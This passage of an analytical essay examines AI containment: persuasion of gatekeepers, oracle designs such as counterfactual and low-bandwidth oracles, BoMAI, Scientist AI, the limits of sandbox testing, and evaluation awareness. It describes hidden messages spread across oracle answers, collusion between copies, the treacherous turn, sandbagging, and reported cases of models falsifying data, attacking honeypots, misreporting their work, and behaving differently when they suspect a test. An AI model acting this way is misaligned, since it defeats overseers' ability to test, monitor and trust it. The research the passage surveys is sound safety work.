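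Hidden reviewers should also make it harder for the AI to tailor its arguments. Tuxedage blamed his loss to Alexei mainly on misreading Alexei's personality, and he would have known even less about a reviewer he had never met. But a hidden reviewer still reads what the AI wrote, so an argument that works on most people could work on the reviewer too.

### Measured persuasion

Researchers can now use an actual AI in the role that a human played in Yudkowsky's 2002 experiment. The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AIs and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations.

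In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the new ratings with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

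| Persuaders | Number | Points by which they shifted opinion | Additional points for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not produce a statistically clear improvement.

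The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

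Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt the partner had lied or made things up. This matters because a gatekeeper would need to notice when a boxed system was lying.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants chose to give to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

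### From changing an opinion to opening a box

A gatekeeper's decision differs from all of these. The participants had no duty to refuse and had not prepared to resist, and nobody had warned them that their partner might be hostile. Many people would gladly give a well-known charity up to a pound, whereas a gatekeeper would have to do the one thing their job forbids. An average shift of 13 points could also come from many people each becoming slightly warmer towards a proposal without any of them acting on it, so it does not mean that 13 per cent of people would break a rule.

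People who began by opposing a proposal are somewhat closer to the gatekeeper's position. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of them supported the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of people. But opposing a policy in a survey is a much weaker commitment than deciding beforehand to keep a dangerous system locked up.

In other respects the study may understate the risk. A gatekeeper could talk to the same system for hours every day rather than the study's 14 minutes, and later systems may be more persuasive than the ones in the study. Telling gatekeepers that they are talking to an AI may not protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

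In the closest real case, from AISI's tests, an agent pressed a person to approve its malicious code, and the person refused. This is encouraging, but one refusal, like one release, is little evidence of the failure rate.

The study is more directly relevant to how the guarding should be organised. The AI outperformed people in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, even though they had told it simply to provide information. Hiding a reviewer's identity may therefore protect less against such a system than it would have against Tuxedage, who relied on knowing his opponent.

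Making the gatekeeper wait before deciding looks more promising. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not measure the effect after a night or a week, which the designer of a waiting period would want to know. Without a waiting period, even a brief change of mind could be enough to release the AI, and the gatekeeper may be unable to undo that.

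Operators could also limit a boxed system to short, slow messages. In the study, this reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of the coached debaters, who still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. To reduce the risk further, operators would also have to restrict what the system may say.

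## Armstrong's oracle proposals: restricting what the system may answer

Operators of a boxed system can limit the length and speed of its messages, and they can also decide which answers it may choose between and which answers earn it a reward. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed such restrictions with Sandberg and Bostrom in *Thinking inside the box*. Five years later, he and Xavier O'Rourke proposed two designs.

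### Ways to control an oracle

The 2012 paper makes three assumptions about a finished oracle, without addressing how to build one. The oracle runs on bounded hardware, so it can be physically enclosed. Its operators can switch it off and restart it from an earlier state. Its background knowledge is stored in a separate read-only module, which they can connect or remove.

A current language model fits the first two assumptions fairly well, because its weights are a file that does not change while it answers. It does not fit the third, because training stores its knowledge in the same weights it reasons with, so nobody can cleanly remove what it knows about chemistry.

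Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom find weaknesses both in methods that limit what the oracle can do and in methods that shape its goals. Physical isolation is the easiest method and combines well with the others, but it doesn't prevent the harm people may do by acting on an answer. Restricting the form of the answers, for example to yes or no, limits the oracle's ability to persuade people but also makes its answers less useful.

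Operators can also control what the oracle knows. Without the module on human psychology, it should find people harder to manipulate. But a very intelligent system may infer a good deal from little evidence, and every question reveals something about the person asking it. An oracle that knew nothing about people would also be of little use in medicine or economics. Another idea is to place the oracle in a virtual world so that it can't be sure whether an opportunity to misbehave is real, but the builders would then have to deceive a system more intelligent than they are.

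Restarting the oracle after each answer prevents it from remembering a plan between conversations, but its questioners still remember its answers. An answer could contain a phrase that somebody is likely to repeat in a later question, and the restarted oracle might recognise the phrase as a message from its earlier self.

Several oracles could check one another's work, but they might all gain from the same deception. Two copies of the same program may each be able to predict, without communicating, that the other will join in. If the oracles disagree, people have to judge between arguments they can't follow.

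The most obvious way to shape the oracle's goals is to give it rules. A person would use common sense to interpret "answer truthfully and do no harm", but a programmer has to define every word for the oracle. Operators could reward good answers instead, but the oracle might then try to take control of the reward, or tell its operators what they want to hear.

Armstrong's own method is utility indifference. Suppose an oracle expects a value of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if its operators switch it off, so it has a reason to interfere with the switch. If the designers add a compensating 8 whenever the operators use the switch, the oracle expects 10 either way and gains nothing by interfering. The method requires an explicit goal function that the designers can edit, which today's language models do not have. It also gives the oracle no reason to keep the switch working.

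The paper concludes that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous, which seems right. Limits on what an oracle can do would stop a careless system more reliably than a scheming one. Methods that shape an oracle's goals would also make an unrestricted AI safer if they worked, though an oracle's goals may be simpler to write down.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

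*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic model in which the box is perfect, but the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping. At least one answer it could give would lead its readers to release it, and an ordinary oracle in this position gives that answer.

The counterfactual oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program then waits for the real outcome, measures how close the answer was, and rewards the oracle accordingly.

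Let F be the quantity people want to predict and o the oracle's answer. Let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Since only erased answers count, the oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't persuade anyone, so there is nothing to gain from making it persuasive.

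Suppose the engineers who run an electricity grid ask the oracle for the probability of a major blackout this winter. F is 1 if there is a blackout and 0 if there isn't. The chance is 30 per cent if nobody reads the forecast. If the engineers read "30 per cent", they buy reserve capacity and the chance falls to 5 per cent. The erasure rate is 1 per cent. The score is 1 − (F − o)², where o is the oracle's answer, and an answer that is not a number scores 0.

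| The oracle's answer | Expected score if erased | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.7275 | 0.007275 |
| 30 per cent | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
| 90 per cent | 0.43 | 0.0043 |
| A letter that would persuade the engineers to release it | 0 | 0 |

The last column is one hundredth of the one before it, because the other 99 per cent of cases give no reward. Doubling the erasure rate would double every figure in the last column without changing which answer is best. The oracle gains nothing from the letter, because the engineers can read it only after the oracle has shut down with zero reward, and they never see it if an erasure occurs.

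When an erasure occurs, the engineers have to go through the winter without the forecast. They must not ask a second oracle either, because the first could predict that they would read the second one's warning and buy the reserve capacity, and it would then answer 5 per cent. The oracle must also be unable to influence erasures, since with the score used here it could increase its reward by making them more frequent.

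Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument also assumes that the oracle pursues only this reward. A network trained on such rewards might acquire a different aim that also produced good forecasts, such as getting people to act on them. The scoring would then not stop it from writing the letter in the 99 per cent of cases where somebody reads the answer. The automatic program is another possible weak point, because it has to read the erased answers. A program that accepts only a number between 0 and 1 gives an attacker far fewer options than one that accepts free text.

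### What an unread forecast is worth

The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which is what people usually want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that predictions of future risks ought to be self-negating. It also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. No real answer is lost, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads the forecast.

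For other questions, the unread answer is less helpful. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

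For example, a company would earn 6 if the oracle published no prediction. The trained oracle predicts 6, investors respond, and the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only published prediction that would come true is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read a counterfactual answer knows its premise is false. He would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer, but that question can have several correct answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. An answer of 10 per cent would come true if investors believed it, and so would an answer of 90 per cent. An oracle that picks one of these therefore determines her chances, and a capable system might learn to pick whichever outcome suited it.

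Heitzig's solution is to report a range, chosen by a rule that people fix in advance. In the simplest version, the range starts at the outcome if the oracle gave no answer. It ends at the figure people would reach by repeatedly publishing the latest prediction and correcting it. For the company, the successive figures are 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on up to 10.5, so the oracle reports "6 to 10.5". This assumes that the reaction to a published range always falls within the span of reactions to the single figures in it.

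The rule removes the oracle's discretion but makes its answers somewhat less useful. Under a variant that treats all self-fulfilling answers alike, the oracle would answer that the founder's chance is between 10 and 90 per cent, a range she could have guessed without it.

### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle gives answers that people do read, but it must choose them from a list that people have already judged safe. A choice from N answers carries at most log₂ N bits of information, so the limit is one bit for yes or no, five for a list of 32, and ten for a list of 1,024.

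Over many questions, k answers can carry up to k × log₂ N bits. A laboratory that asked 100 questions a day, each with 32 possible answers, would receive up to 500 bits a day, or 182,500 bits a year. That is enough for about 3,800 words of uncompressed English, even if each answer is harmless on its own.

Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it might spread a dangerous message over many safe-looking replies. In their example, operators trust no message longer than five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can judge the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a message that frees them both. The remedy is to check and reward the first oracle's answer, then shut that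 oracle down before starting the second.

The limit on a single answer holds whatever the oracle's goals are, so it is more robust than the counterfactual design's guarantee. Protection over many answers, like that guarantee, does depend on the oracle's goals. Operators who are unsure of those goals would have to count the total bits across all answers.

Operators can sometimes reward these answers even when they can't recognise the right one. Suppose they ask which of several research projects to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and, for comparison, another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The worst questions for this design are those where naming an outcome makes it happen, such as which share price will rise most.

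What is on the list matters more than its length. If a company's chemists list 1,000 compounds that they already consider safe to test, the worst the oracle can do is waste their time. But the list can't contain a drug that nobody thought of. Chemists often estimate that there are about 10⁶⁰ possible small drug-like molecules. An oracle allowed to name any of them would need only about 200 bits to do so, and the molecule it chose could be a cure or a poison.

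### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that allows much freer answers and aims to remove any incentive for the system to influence the outside world. The design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, meaning it chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward.

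BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. To open the door, the operator presses a button that ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero before the door opens. BoMAI maximises its reward for the current episode alone, and that reward is fixed before it could affect anything outside, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

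The system has to learn this, and it might learn something slightly different. The reward that the operator types is also stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is the number in memory, and that it could trick the operator into having somebody alter that number later. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, this belief would fit its experience just as well as the true one.

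Cohen and colleagues address this through the system's initial beliefs. BoMAI considers many possible models of the world, each limited to ℓ memory cells for computing what happens during an episode. Each model's starting weight is proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model with 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room, so it should start with less weight.

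They call a model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the system's own actions in that episode have caused. Their theorem is that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on benign models and never leaves them approaches one. The proof has three steps:

1. BoMAI's favoured model eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour very accurately.
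2. If the penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will probably, from some point on, never favour a model that needs more memory than the true one.
3. By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one, so BoMAI will not favour it.

The assumption in the third step is plausible but unproved. Cohen and colleagues support it by reporting that, among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. They also assume that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. This makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, because it has to simulate the whole world and a great many alternatives. Finally, they assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information leaves the closed room. Covert channels make the latter hard to ensure.

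The theorem also sets no limit on how many episodes BoMAI might need before it settles on benign models. It might need a million, and it could be dangerous in any of them. Cohen and colleagues make a reasonable argument, though not as part of the proof, that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

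BoMAI's lack of ambition does not make its answers good, either. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only where the operator can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. It might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works against an open threat, but it doesn't protect an operator who leaves with a convincing but faulty recipe for a medicine.

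### The system's arms and legs

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a useful box can't be safe. The boxed AI in their example can act on the world through Alice, its only contact, and they say nobody can ensure that it does so only for good purposes. Each of these designs responds to a different part of that argument.

The low-bandwidth oracle meets it best. Alice acts only on options that she or her colleagues understood beforehand, so the AI can influence her choice but can't make her do anything unfamiliar. This restriction also means the AI can't invent anything.

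A counterfactual oracle might give Alice a forecast, which she can understand even if she couldn't have made it. This kind of oracle is poorly suited to inventions, because its reward has to come from cases in which nobody reads the answer. To score a new medicine, an automatic system would have to make it and test it on somebody without anyone having read the recipe, which would let the AI act in the world without going through Alice.

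BoMAI can give Alice a full blueprint. If the theorem holds, BoMAI has no incentive to use her for its own purposes, but it also has no incentive to consider what the blueprint leads to after she leaves the room. Alice still doesn't understand what she is building, so the argument also applies to an indifferent AI.

A better approach is to ask narrow questions whose answers people can check independently. Suppose Alice wants to know which two prime numbers multiply to give a certain 600-digit number. An ordinary computer has no known way to find them in a reasonable time, but it can multiply the AI's two proposed numbers in a fraction of a second, so Alice can check the answer without trusting the AI.

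This question also limits how much the AI can communicate through its choice of answer. If a check accepts M different answers, the AI can send up to log₂ M bits by choosing among them. If Alice always asks for the smaller prime first, only one answer is acceptable, so the AI can choose only whether to answer. The AI has more freedom with a mathematical proof, which can be written in many ways. If Alice only needs to know whether the theorem is true, a program can check the proof and pass on a single bit.

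So the trade-off between usefulness and safety is not always as steep as the argument implies. An answer can be long and hard to find, yet able to do almost nothing except be correct. But medicines and machines have no such check, and even a correct answer can be harmful. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on nobody being able to factor numbers like Alice's, so the correct factors could let her read other people's messages, and she could not learn whose by multiplying the factors to check them.

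### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal of this kind comes from Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would help with research and act as a guardrail for AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal argument for its safety.

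In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and aim to limit only the first two. Boxing a system limits its affordances. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain an already fully formed superintelligence. They would instead train the AI so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

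The central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. If a web page claims that a drug is safe, the training data record that a certain author made the claim on a certain date, and the Predictor must separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true. This separation is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people, including their goals and lies. Bengio and colleagues set out what converting the data this way must achieve but do not give an algorithm for doing it.

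Training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning nothing may reward a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with the training of current assistants, which rewards them for pleasing people and so, in effect, for the results of what they write. The rule even bars developers from choosing between saved versions according to how well their predictions did after release, which is an ordinary way to improve a product.

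A separate program uses the Predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent proposing to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of a specified harm at 1 in 10,000 without the patch and 1 in 1,000 with it. The patch raises the odds of harm about tenfold, so a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block it.

The danger is that training might produce a Predictor that hides harm from the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

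P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they sort all possible Predictors into bands by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a disaster required the Predictor to miss the danger in 40 separate queries, each with an independent 50% chance of a miss, its probability would be about one in a trillion. But errors in a trained network are often related. A single learned error, such as treating everything a certain supplier makes as harmless, could cause all 40 misses.

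The case for a small C is that training contains no signal favouring dangerous Predictors. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also stressed that agentic predictors are exponentially rare. Rarity alone is not very reassuring, because networks that can write correct French are exponentially rare too, and training still produces them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the absence of a signal, which Bengio and colleagues present as a condition that training must meet. They accept that accidental correlations could still favour dangerous Predictors to some extent.

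*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, doubts that the method would work in practice or in theory, and expects a successful Scientist AI to run into the same alignment failures as an agent. Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from their proof, including deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from a lack of data, and unsafe agents that other people build around the Predictor. They also concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

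Unlike the older oracles, Scientist AI would let Alice ask its Predictor what a blueprint would do before she built it, even if she couldn't follow the drawings. But she would be trusting the Predictor on the questions she can't check. The proof covers only harm that could be foreseen from the data, and Bengio and colleagues say that whether the data reveal the relevant hazards is a separate question. For example, an honest Predictor trained on everything chemists knew in 1930 would probably have approved chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators.

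## What tests inside a box can show

If a sandbox lets nothing out, its operators can run the system inside as many times as they like and count how often it does something forbidden. How well this count predicts the system's behavior in use depends on how many runs they watch and whether the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Counting clean runs

A program that balances an electricity grid does not behave differently because its grid is simulated, so its tests raise only the statistical problem. As with escapes from the box on the Moon, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each run fails independently with probability *p*. When *p* equals 3/*n*, this chance is close to 5 per cent, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ approaches e⁻³, or 0.0498, as *n* grows. If *p* were above 3/*n*, *n* runs without a failure would therefore be unlikely, so statisticians give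 3/*n* as an upper bound on *p* with 95 per cent confidence.

Ten thousand test runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. Within that bound, a program used a billion times could still fail 300,000 times. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion runs would take three billion clean runs, or about 95 years of testing at one run a second.

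The bound applies only to uses that resemble the tests, and even a small difference can invalidate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of the company's flagship model, includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. Those 20,000 runs give a bound of 0.015 per cent, but the rate without the explanation was 0.17 per cent, more than eleven times as high.

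More testing of the same kind won't reveal failures in situations the testers never thought of. If one use in a thousand involves such a situation, and the program always fails there, a billion uses will produce a million failures, no matter how many tests the program passed.

Testers also have to notice failures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The grading software flagged some runs, and peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader because the model's account of its work looked honest. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

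OpenAI used the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, to test whether models would attack a machine they had no permission to attack. It planted a second copy of the answer on that machine as a honeypot. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that the two models differ on this task, but OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, adds that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being well aligned, even if it were not faking.

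### The treacherous turn

A system that expects to be released if it behaves well has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this point to criticise judging an AI by its conduct in a sandbox. He argued that a hostile system would cooperate while it was weak and stop pretending once nobody could stop it, a change he called the treacherous turn.

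Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system can pretend to be safe. Examiners might start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has dangerous aims, and a safe system might pass their test 99 per cent of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. But a dangerous system that knows what the examiners want may also pass 99 per cent of the time. A pass then leaves the chance at 10 per cent, and so do a hundred passes if the system pretends equally well each time.

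Bostrom added that such a system might deliberately fail some tests to appear weaker than it was, which researchers now call sandbagging. He also described a treacherous turn that involves no deception. An AI built to make its sponsor happy might do so in ordinary ways until it became able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Examiners who looked for a plot before then would find nothing, because the AI would not have been hiding one.

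To pass a test by deception, a system must have aims that reach beyond the test, work out that its release depends on its conduct, recognise when it is being tested, and keep behaving well until it is released. BoMAI, which is designed to pursue only reward within the current episode, would gain nothing by waiting for release if its theorem holds. Whether today's models have lasting aims of their own is disputed, but researchers can measure how well the models recognise a test.

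### How often models recognise a test

Most measurements of evaluation awareness rely on the chain of thought. A second model reads it and flags remarks such as "this could be a test". According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, testers first saw unprompted remarks of this kind in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in maybe 1 or 2 per cent of cases. The overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits.

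In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on tests that gave models a chance to hide or distort information that mattered to the people they worked for. During an experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

Apollo later tested GPT-6 Astra over three days in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. At OpenAI's "xhigh" effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing period was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Apollo had taken a similar view of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6.

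A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by AISI of two Claude models:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

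The newer model was far better at identifying tests, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was much less aware of them. Written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide to what some newer models are doing. Asking a model afterwards may itself make the model suspect a test, and the answer doesn't establish what it had recognised while it was working.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

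A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1 per cent.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and at AISI found that models' stated awareness of being tested inflates their measured safety (*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*). Comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't can't establish the cause. A request for help with a bomb may make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, and it might have refused without the suspicion. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers have to change the suspicion while keeping the task the same.

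The easiest way to check whether a model behaves differently under test is to tell it that it is being tested. peralice added a line to a honeypot task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

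*AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) reports a broader experiment on ten models. Each model was told either that its answers might be monitored or that they might not be, and then had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. Rule-following differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. An explicit announcement is a stronger cue than a model's own suspicion, so these figures may overstate the effect of suspicion alone.

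Another method is to edit the model's reasoning. In 2025 experiments, Apollo and OpenAI changed the rate of covert actions by inserting or removing passages about being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the kind of suspicion matters too. The paper tested Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on a safety benchmark. The model refused more often when it suspected any kind of test than when it suspected none. But it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought someone was testing its limits. The paper also checked whether these thoughts caused the difference by inserting them into reasoning that had contained none. It reports that 10 of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction.

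Models can do worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their output mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

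The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect the warning did so 61.3 per cent of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions respected it only 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because an unexpected warning looks like an attack. The comparison matched test and real use only approximately, and it covered only six models. Even so, the result is evidence against treating a test score as the best behaviour a model is capable of.

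Researchers can also change the numbers a model computes as it runs. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness. This result may show how the model would act if it believed nobody was watching, but it does not establish this.

Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested can also damage its ability to refuse harmful requests, and this damage can be mistaken for the model misbehaving because it believes it is unobserved. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their ordinary values almost eliminated stated awareness and, in one model, QwQ-32B, also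 reduced refusals of harmful requests. But the loss of the written suspicion explained only 4 to 10 per cent of that reduction. The same neurons also contribute directly to refusing, and when Feng and colleagues suppressed awareness while preserving that contribution, about half of the lost refusals came back.

Removing mentions of testing from a model's reasoning does not necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. They regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still had a gap of 7.0 percentage points between tests and real use, and a smaller model had a gap of 65.3 points. Because training had created the gap, the experiment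 shows that models can adapt to tests without mentioning them, but not how common this is.

Developers could publish more about how test awareness affects models' choices. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimated whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is reasonable, because the effect varies widely in size and can go in either direction, so nobody can apply a standard discount to a test score.

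### Looking inside a running model

If a model's behavior and written reasoning can both mislead, examiners might learn more from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Unlike weights, activations exist only during a run, so examiners still have to run the model in a box.

A probe is a simple calculation on a model's activations, meant to detect some state of the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction, *v*. A new text with activations *a* gets the score *a*·*v*, which is found by multiplying each number in *a* by the matching number in *v* and adding the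 results.

A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough for an example. If they average (3, 1) for real users and (1, 1) for evaluators, *v* is (2, 0), and the averages score 6 and 2. A new text with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, so the probe groups it with the real users. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

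Heidari and colleagues tried this on six open models. Given a random real conversation and a random benchmark question, the probe at the best layer of each model would tell which was which more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the probe's scores barely correlated with how strongly the models wrote about being tested. It may have detected awareness that the models left unstated, or only that benchmark questions read differently from real conversations.

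Telling these apart requires knowing what a model has recognised. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the sign "§" to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to keep that judgement out of its reasoning. Ten probes and two other families of methods, given no information about the sign, all failed to predict reliably when it would appear. This was meant to be an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. The sign appeared on 99.7 per cent of questions from one well-known exam-style benchmark but on only 5 per cent of the harmful requests in another, so it may track exam questions better than tests in general.

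Auditing games measure whether examiners can find something they know might be there. One group trains a secret into a model, and another searches for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an aim in a model and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the weights and the training data.

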